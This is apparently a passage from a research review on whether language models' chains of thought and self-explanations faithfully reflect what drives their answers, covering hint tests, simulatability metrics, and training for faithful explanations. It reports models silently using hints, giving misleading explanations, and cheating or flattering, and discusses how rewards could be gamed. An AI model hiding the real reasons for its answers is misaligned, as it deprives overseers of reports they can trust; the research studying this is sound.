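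They are right that an omission isn't always a falsehood, but leaving out the hint is a serious omission because the hint is the one thing known to have changed the answer. It is like leaving troponin out of the explanation for the heart patient. The temple-mound response also put a false claim in the hint's place.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful without a hidden plan. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to bring up next, and a hint can bias each one slightly. The finished text may then look reasonable throughout but never mention the hint.

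### Reasoning that the answer needs

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, argues that these tests use hints that are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model may need to write those steps down to use it, and anyone can then read them. METR worries less about small omissions than about complicated plans such as sabotage, which would probably also need written steps.

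METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models always got wrong on their own, and added clues of varying difficulty. In one clue, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta, leaving 8 inches, and the answer to the problem is the original length plus 4. The model has to work out that 8 + 3 + 4 = 15. METR counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model, without writing any, gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model might have hidden its use of the clue.

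METR used a lenient standard for that result. A run passed if the reasoning either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and reasoning that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 would pass even if the model wrote that the idea came to it in a dream. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models did so unreliably, even for difficult clues. The evidence therefore shows that necessary calculations are hard to hide, but not that models truthfully report where an idea came from.

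METR also tested models from 2025 and used an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (2026) also supports the main point. It repeats a separate experiment by Emmons and colleagues on a wider range of models. Models silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, with the largest effect in GPT-5.5, but hardly ever did so with complex hints.

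Gema and colleagues' results also fit this argument, since tailoring an answer to someone's politics takes no calculation. They had GPT-5.6-Luna rate how likely answers were to be tailored. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rate the tailored one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning raised this by at most two percentage points when the opinion was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool.

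A correct answer is stronger evidence for the reasoning behind it when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. A model that has to write down each carried digit to add two long numbers will usually get the sum wrong if it makes a mistake in the steps. But "tree" is easy to guess without any argument about squirrels, so guessing it correctly is weaker evidence that the argument is right. One can test whether an answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and, as Young recounts, found that the effect varied substantially from task to task.

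## Self-explanations scored by whether they predict the model's behaviour

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer a different question, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*. An explanation that only restates the original answer is useless for this. The test therefore avoids the main difficulty of leakage-adjusted simulatability, in which readers predicted the same answer that the explanation came with.

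Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In a real case, GPT-4 wrote that it would be hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork isn't common there. But when asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered "no".

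The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write several related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. People decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Questions with no implied answer drop out.
4. The model answers the remaining questions. *Precision* is the share of its answers that match the implied ones.

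Precision on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions was 81% to 84% for GPT-4 and about 77% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% for guessing. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect bad explanations.

Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise than others. The correlation between precision and people's plausibility ratings was 0.01, while different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.39. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by editing the text so that the answer would change. Telling the models to look for evidence-like words first made their edits more like people's but less faithful to the model.

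Precision can be high even when an explanation is unhelpful, because someone who knows that penguins can't fly may correctly predict a good model's answer without reading the explanation.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should reveal the model's criteria for deciding, and so help an observer predict its answers to related inputs. They therefore compare the predictions of readers who have the explanation with those of readers who don't.

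Mayne, Kang and colleagues also wanted a replacement for hint tests, which produce no evidence when a model ignores the hint. In an online summary of their paper, they report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call this the vanishing signal problem. Newer models still followed some hints in Redwood Research's tests, so "vanishing" is too strong, but a test that depends on misleading the model becomes less informative as models get harder to mislead.

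Their measure is *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70% of the model's answers without the explanation and 78% with it, they gain 8 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 27%. Perfect prediction would give 100%, and an explanation that made predictions worse would give a negative score. Dividing by the possible gain allows for readers who start with high accuracy, but it also magnifies small differences, so a reader who improves from 90% to 93% gets an NSG of 30%.

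As Jacovi and Goldberg recommended, the measure doesn't use correct labels or people's opinions of the explanation. Leaving out correct labels matters because the models were often wrong. Their average accuracy on the six datasets with known answers ranged from 39% to 67%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing, and driving dilemmas, and drew 1,000 pairs of original and follow-up questions for each. Five language models served as readers. They received the original question, the tested model's answer and the follow-up, and predicted the tested model's answer to the follow-up with and without the explanation.

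Except in the driving dilemmas, the follow-up was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues chose existing records because an earlier method, which changed one feature at a time, had produced impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The claim that the follow-ups come from real data is true for only five of the seven datasets, because the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the driving dilemmas.

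### What the explanations added

Explanations improved the readers' average accuracy for every model. The table shows five of the 18.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

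These include the lowest score and the highest, which belongs to Gemma 3 4B, a small model that does poorly on the tasks themselves. It may follow cruder rules that are easier to put into words. Chen and colleagues similarly conjectured that precision depends more on how complicated the model's decision process is than on how accurate the model is.

NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. A smaller test with questions about social stereotypes also gave low scores, 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another. A high score on medical records is therefore poor evidence that a model explains its moral choices faithfully.

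Some of the remaining errors come from randomness in the models' answers. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions repeatedly and calculated that a reader who always predicted the most common answer to each question would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

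### Explanations that misled every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. Among the ten models for which they report the rate of such explanations, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition doesn't require that the readers would have been right without the explanation, so the rate probably includes some cases where every reader would have been wrong anyway.

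In one of these cases, the driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 stayed on course when that killed four men, and wrote that this is generally better than swerving into people who weren't in the car's path. The readers therefore expected it to stay on course again when the men and women changed places, but it swerved.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. The phrase about a principle of not taking active measures appears in its transcript, although the paper's main text attributes it to GPT-5.2. Each model answered each question only once, so either reversal could be partly random, but someone reading the explanations would still have had no warning of it.

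In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. It called her occupation the dominant factor and didn't mention race or marital status. It predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. Two features changed, so this pair alone can't show whether race, marital status or both made the difference.

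Such cases don't seem to reflect a general tendency to hide bias. In the income questions, changing the person's race, sex or age didn't make highly misleading explanations more common, but changing the person's education made such explanations at least 1.4 times as common. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

### Explanations written by other models

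Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a reader, whoever wrote it. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table covers the top three models in each family.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
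| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one example that illustrates why, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Sonnet's on her pay and position being low for her age and education. In a follow-up case, an employee who had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five readers predicted both answers correctly from each model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

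About nine-tenths of the NSG score remains when another model writes the explanation, so most of a high score is not evidence that a model has reported something particular to itself. The explanations could still be true, since models trained on similar text may well decide for similar reasons.

Mayne and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that self-explanations contain information an outsider couldn't derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The self-explanations were compared with those of another model, which was explaining its own answer and had never seen how the first model answered anything else. An outsider who had studied hundreds of the first model's answers might have explained its behaviour better.

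*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a fairer comparison by training two small models on the same data about one model's behaviour. The model learning about itself predicted that behaviour no better than the other model did. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain itself can describe its own behaviour better than its training examples did. Even if models do have an advantage in predicting themselves, Mayne and colleagues note that it needn't come from introspection, because a model may have learned facts about itself during training.

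### How the choice of reader changes the score

Weaker readers gained more from the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The formula gives an NSG of about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

Without explanations, readers too often expected the model to change its answer, and part of the gain came from correcting this. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Attaching the same sentence to every answer, such as "this model rarely changes its answer over small differences", might therefore earn a positive score without giving a reason for any of the answers.

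A capable reader may also solve the task and pay little attention to the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers and had them predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a reader who always gave the correct label would match its output 50% of the time. Given only the task and the class names, readers matched more than 70% of outputs on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

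Adding explanations made little difference, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method associated dentists with teeth and dental qualifications, while another presented words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the dentist class. Readers scored 71.2% with either method's explanations.

Hiding the class names should force readers to use the explanations, but it also reintroduces leakage. Poché and colleagues renamed the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, then tried an explanation that only linked each label to its real name, such as "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a leaky explanation as a control, testing more of the classifier's mistakes and using several readers. Explanations gave small gains with three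 of their four readers but not with the fourth.

### People as readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models. They used the same collection of yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues and created seven sets of follow-ups. Language models wrote three sets freely. The other four came from controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding background facts.

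Explanations raised a weaker reader model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These figures may overstate what the readers learned, because some of the gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. On one set of follow-ups, the weaker reader scored 40.5% without explanations, worse than a coin toss, probably because declining to guess counted as an error.

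The 28 human participants improved much less when they read GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by six points for follow-ups with added facts but fell by two for those GPT-3.5 wrote. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

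Their written comments help explain the weak result. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. One person read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and from that wrongly predicted the model's answer about police officers.

Model readers were also a poor substitute for people in this study, since their yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their readers had the narrower task of deciding what an explanation logically implied.

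### Long explanations and inserted words

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models with a different kind of follow-up. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the word.

In one example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and Qwen 2.5 72B has to decide whether the text implies that the man is outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text didn't settle this. When the word "grayish" was added to describe the building, the model gave a 93.8% probability that the text implied he was outdoors. It explained its answer by saying that he was sweeping the ground, and it didn't mention "grayish".

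The simplest score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues call a score *α-gameable* if a model can reach α even when whether it mentions a word is statistically unrelated to how influential the word was. The simple score is 1-gameable, while the correlation between mention and influence is at most 0-gameable.

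Correlation has its own problem, because it depends on how many of the inserted words matter. Let T be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F the share of other words they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others. The correlation is then

√k (T − F) / √[(Tk + F)((1 − T)k + 1 − F)]

On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. The table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation.

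| Style | T | F | Correlation if half the words matter | Correlation if 1.4% matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 30% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Detailed | 80% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The detailed style wins if half the words matter and loses if very few do, even though the explanations are the same. Siegel and colleagues avoid this by asking each model for explanations of five lengths, plotting T against F, and measuring the area under the curve. The score runs from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on k.

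By this measure, larger models did better than smaller ones within each family. Mayne and colleagues found the same trend among the Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. These results are compatible because Siegel and colleagues' test only requires an explanation to mention an inserted word, whereas NSG requires the reader to work out what effect a change will have.

The proofs rule out only the crudest ways to cheat. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since the test inserts no other words. Similarly, a model could game NSG by listing its answers for every patient who differs in one or two features. The list would be true and predict perfectly, but it wouldn't give a reason for any answer.

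### False reasons that predict

A false reason can also score well if it usually goes along with the true one. Suppose a model's answers about heart disease depend only on whether exercise causes chest pain, but the model gives the patient's age as its reason. A reader who believes this and predicts the model's answers for 100 other patients can still be right about most of them if age and this kind of chest pain usually go together in those patients.

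| What differs from the first patient | Patients | Model's answer | Reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and chest pain | 40 | Changes | A change |
| Neither of these | 40 | Stays the same | No change |
| Age only | 10 | Stays the same | A change |
| Chest pain only | 10 | Changes | No change |

The reader is right for 80 patients. If the reader would have been right for 60 without the explanation, NSG is 20/40, or 50%, which is higher than any of the 18 models scored. The reader would be wrong about all of the last 20 patients.

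Follow-ups from real records make this problem more likely because they preserve the correlations between features. Changing one feature at a time would separate age from chest pain, but it can produce the impossible patients that Mayne and colleagues wanted to avoid. A good test probably needs both kinds of follow-up, with extra pairs in which normally correlated features do not change together.

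Siegel and colleagues describe a more general way this can happen. Training teaches models to give explanations that people find plausible. If a problem has one natural way to solve it and the model is good at solving it, the plausible explanation will also predict the model's answers, even if the model isn't reporting its own process. They suggest testing models on tasks with several plausible routes to an answer. The employee example is such a task, and each model's own explanation did identify the route it took. But it is one chosen example, and the average advantage of self-explanations was only a few points.

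### True reasons that don't predict

An explanation may be true but too narrow to cover the follow-up question. Chen and colleagues quote a model that compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some people thought this implied an answer about turtles and sharks, because one could compare their lifespans too, but others thought it implied nothing because it mentioned neither animal. Chen and colleagues leave out questions with no implied answer when they calculate precision, whereas under NSG the explanation would count as no help.

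The reader may also not know the background assumptions behind the model's answers. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that correctly explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know what weight the model assigns to the bill. Partly for this reason, they keep the follow-ups close to the original. In a test with Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the follow-ups differed from the original in more features.

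Some true explanations don't help predict a model's choices because those choices had no stable basis. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that both outcomes were equally bad and that it was choosing arbitrarily. If it was, the explanation was accurate but couldn't help a reader predict the next choice. Checking whether the choice was arbitrary would require asking the same question many times, which the main experiment didn't include.

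The form of an explanation also matters. Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the chains of thought that preceded them. Readers predicted the models' behaviour better from the explanations, even though these averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The chains of thought may have been less faithful, or the relevant reasons may just have been harder to find in them. NSG can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

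## Training models to give explanations that predict their behaviour

A developer who can measure how well a model's explanations predict its behaviour can also train the model to score higher. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* with the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. Unlike STaR's filter, the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

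### How the training works

1. The researchers make pairs of questions. In one version, they add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question is the same one without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking about "least" instead of "most".
2. The model answers both questions, writing out its reasoning.
3. The simulator reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts its answer to the changed question. For comparison, it also predicts without the reasoning.
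4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it. With cues, the new version says openly that the cue influenced the answer. The copy has ten attempts to write something from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, for up to six rounds.

For each question, training tries to maximise

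R log p(successful reasoning) + 0.4 R log(1 − p(failed reasoning))

where p is the probability that the model writes that reasoning and its answer. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

Hase and Potts kept only the related questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator could not predict well just by solving the questions itself.

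One example was a physics question about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, wrote only that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, and wrote that the marked answer "seems wrong physically" but that it would follow the comment anyway. The simulator could then predict that the model would answer "twice as much" without the comment.

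### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

The training worked well with cues. On four datasets, a score that penalises both missed influence and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer before training and 87% afterwards, when it raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The gains extended to cues not used in training. A smaller model trained on general exam questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions.

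With related questions, simulator accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, since the simulator also improved when it didn't see the reasoning. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, accuracy did not rise.

The method also failed on cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, although the model had learned the training examples perfectly. Training on cues didn't help with related questions, nor did training on related questions help with cues.

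In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original. The model then had to guess which cue to discuss. If it described how it would treat a comment but the changed question added a professor's opinion, its reasoning was useless to the simulator. They suspect that related questions are difficult for the same reason, since a model can't easily explain how it uses a feature if it doesn't know which feature will change.

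### True causes, convenient wording or changed behaviour

One reading of these results is that the reward selects for explanations that identify the real causes of the model's answers. If an explanation attributes an answer to the wrong part of the prompt, a simulator that relies on it will make wrong predictions when someone removes that part. This argument suits cues well because a cue can be removed without changing anything else in the question. In the Mars example, the explanation attributes the answer to the comment, and deleting the comment confirms this.

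The opposing reading is that the reward requires only a match between the simulator's prediction and the model's answer. The model could achieve this with phrases that happen to lead the simulator to the right prediction. It could also change its answers to fit its explanations.

The simulator's weights are fixed, so it can't learn a code jointly with the model writing the explanations. Training can still favour any phrases that change the simulator's predictions, and the rewriting step retries until one works. The published examples are in plain English that a person could also use to predict the model's behaviour, so a code is unlikely in those cases.

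A stronger test would be to train a model with one simulator and evaluate it with another. The method worked with both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 as simulators, but the main experiments don't switch simulators after training. Reinforcement learning without rewriting depended much more on the simulator and gave very weak results in most set-ups.

The reward can change the model's behaviour. Reasoning can correct the simulator's prediction only when that prediction would otherwise have been wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the model's answer. A large R therefore rewards the model for following cues as well as for admitting that it did. Hase and Potts report that values above 5 can make the model follow cues more often. They chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models. They also trained on the model's existing answers to the changed questions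 to keep those answers stable.

With these precautions, changes in the model's answers probably explain little of the gain on cues, because a simulator without the reasoning did about as well before training as after. But training may still have changed how the model reaches its answers. Perhaps gpt-oss-120b never worked out the pull on Mars before training, and now does so before deferring to the comment. Its new reasoning would then be true of the trained model but wouldn't show how the original model answered.

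### Explanations that follow a changing model

*Introspective Coupling* tests whether explanations keep up when behaviour changes but the training labels don't. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, exam questions with a hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. All the labels came from the original model's answers. They minimised

explanation error + λ KL(original answers, current answers)

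where the second term discourages changes in the model's ordinary answers.

Some answers changed anyway, so some labels were no longer accurate for the model being trained. Yet its explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases overall, 82% for moral judgments about Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the second term, the answers drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better.

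This match could arise because the explanations followed the answers or because the answers changed to fit the explanations. To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. The copy's explanations were right 78.5% of the time, so the new behaviour was no easier to explain than the old. But the answers could still have changed to fit the particular explanations given by the model that produced them.

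A second experiment is better evidence that explanations follow answers. The researchers also trained the model to answer nonsense questions, such as one about the "microphase label" of a "sorvian crystal specimen", without giving it explanations. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to these questions and 79.8% of its answers to new ones. A model that hadn't seen the nonsense questions predicted the first model's explanations only at chance. Because this training determined the answers directly, the explanations must have adapted to them.

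The researchers also tested whether the answer and the explanation share computation. They copied internal activity from one prompt into another at many points in the network and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with both terms, 0.53 in the model trained without the second term, and 0.20 before training. There would be no reason to expect this if explanations were only wording that suits an outside reader. The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, because the correlation appeared only when copying in one direction.

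It isn't clear when explanations will follow behaviour. In an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, about 70% of the labels had to match the current behaviour for this to happen. But that experiment used a higher learning rate, and wrong labels did much less damage at the usual rate, so 70% is not a general threshold. The effect also appeared with labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although the accuracy of the explanations fell from 88% to 69%. It disappeared when the researchers restricted training to small adjustments of the network's weights, even though the answers still drifted.

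### Training on experimentally tested accounts

Both projects rely mainly on planted cues. CHIVE, the system described in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looks for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model picks out something odd in them. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, and another model judges how well the results support its explanation.

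In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the misleading names seem to have caused it.

The researchers used these investigations for two kinds of training. In one, a model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Both models trained this way improved on new investigations and on planted hints, which were absent from the training data. This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts found. However, the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

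In the other kind of training, models learned to write the explanations themselves. This helped the larger of the two models recognise the influence of hints, but didn't help the smaller one. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A developer who tested them only on weak simulators would have concluded that the training worked. The result shows why the choice of simulator matters, but it doesn't show that rewarding prediction has the same effect, because these models learned by imitating explanations.

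### Whether the model knows something an outsider can't learn

The CHIVE researchers compared models trained on their own behaviour with other models trained on the same data, and found no privileged self-knowledge in either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. A trained model may therefore predict itself just by learning how it tends to behave. Its claims about what causes its behaviour can still be true, since their truth depends on what happens when someone edits the prompt.

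*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role, which answers questions about what the model did or would do in its usual assistant role. Part of the training used experiments generated by CHIVE's method. They tested the observer on problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

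That large gap may overstate the advantage of self-knowledge. GLM-5.3, another outside model, scored 0.828 from transcripts without this training. The two trained outside models may have done badly because the training suited them poorly, not because they lacked access to Qwen's internal activity. The researchers leave open whether the observer reads internal states or has just learned to model the assistant.

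Training the observer also affected the assistant, even though the researchers tried to keep its behaviour unchanged. When they questioned the new assistant directly about its conduct, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They suggest three reasons: its behaviour became easier to recognise, it became better at reporting on itself, or its internal activity became easier to decode. GLM-5.3's score from transcripts rose only from 0.828 to 0.848, which is some evidence that more recognisable behaviour wasn't the main reason. The experiment doesn't separate the three, so training may change the behaviour it is meant to explain.

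### Training explanations to agree with attributions

One can also reward explanations without asking anyone to predict anything. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used feature attribution to estimate how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer, and how much it contributed to the explanation the model then wrote. They compared the two rankings of the m words with Spearman's correlation:

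1 − 6 Σ d² / [m(m² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. If the answer ranks four words 1, 2, 3, 4 and the explanation ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For each question, the model wrote five explanations. Admoni and colleagues then trained it to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. The table shows the average correlation, multiplied by 100, for two Llama models on commonsense questions. The attributions come from LIME.

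| Who answers and who explains | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model does both | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Original answers, trained model explains | 20.2 | 22.7 |
| Trained model does both | 20.6 | 24.7 |

The middle row helps show whether models change to fit their explanations. The larger model kept most of its gain when it explained the original model's answers, so the explanations themselves had improved by this measure. The smaller model lost nearly all of its gain, which may be because training changed which words its answers depended on. Rankings from two different networks may also agree less for other reasons.

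The gains are small. Training on only the best explanations, without the worst for contrast, made the correlation much lower. Human raters found the explanations about equally plausible before and after preference training (2.92 and 2.88 out of 3).

A more serious problem is that improvements under one attribution method mostly didn't carry over to another. LIME and a method based on integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first, out of five, about 20% of the time, which is what random choice would give. Admoni and colleagues nonetheless call the agreement between the two rankings moderate. They argue that the training didn't exploit quirks of one method, because a second measure of similarity also improved, but that measure used the same attributions and so would share their quirks.

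The correlation also doesn't account for an explanation's content. An explanation that a word didn't matter may depend on that word as heavily as an explanation that it did. Deleting the word and asking the question again would distinguish the two.

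## Explanations judged by whether they convince or help people

An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without helping them decide whether to accept its answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports two experiments in which 705 people in total made such decisions, some with explanations and some without.

### Fraudulent emails and two sparrows

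In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person made the final decision on ten items, with one of four levels of help:

- no help
- the model's label
- the label and six concepts, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not
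- the same display, with the option to click a box and see whether the label changed

The concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails, and "striped chest" and "white throat" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten items each person saw. They gave people no feedback on their answers, so people couldn't learn from it how reliable the model was.

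| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and clickable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better in both tasks than people without help, but their lead over people who saw only the model's label was too small to rule out chance. Anyone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so people with concepts did only two or three points better than the model alone.

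The concepts made more difference when the model was wrong about an email. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who got one of these emails wrong had agreed with the model. People who saw only the label did this 45% of the time, compared with 32% for those who also saw fixed concepts. The two groups' overall accuracy differed by just two points, which implies that the concepts hardly affected decisions on emails the model got right. A good explanation should change how much people rely on a model in this way, although the result only just reached statistical significance. The benefit might also be smaller with ordinary emails, because the researchers had removed senders' addresses to stop people from using those instead of the model.

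The sparrow task didn't reproduce this result. Help of any kind raised accuracy from 74% to between 85% and 90% on birds the model classified correctly, but the groups did not differ reliably when the model was wrong.

About a third of the people who could click on concepts never did. Leaving them out raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, reliably above the 79% for the label alone. This may be because people who choose to click are more careful. The researchers think that can't be the whole explanation, since leaving out people who never clicked brought no comparable improvement on emails. But their supplementary figures weaken this argument, because leaving those people out on emails raised the group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds for people without help.

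People who clicked were also less inclined than people who saw only the label to agree that the model could outperform a novice, even on sparrows, where clicking had helped them be more accurate.

### Help from partly false explanations

The email model often got concepts wrong. It labelled 92.3% of the test emails correctly, but it detected "attachment interaction" in only 7% of the emails that the dataset marked as having it. The box for that concept could therefore stay grey even when an email asked the recipient to open a file. The label also depended on how strongly the model detected each concept, which the boxes did not show. The researchers warned people that the same pattern of boxes could come with different labels.

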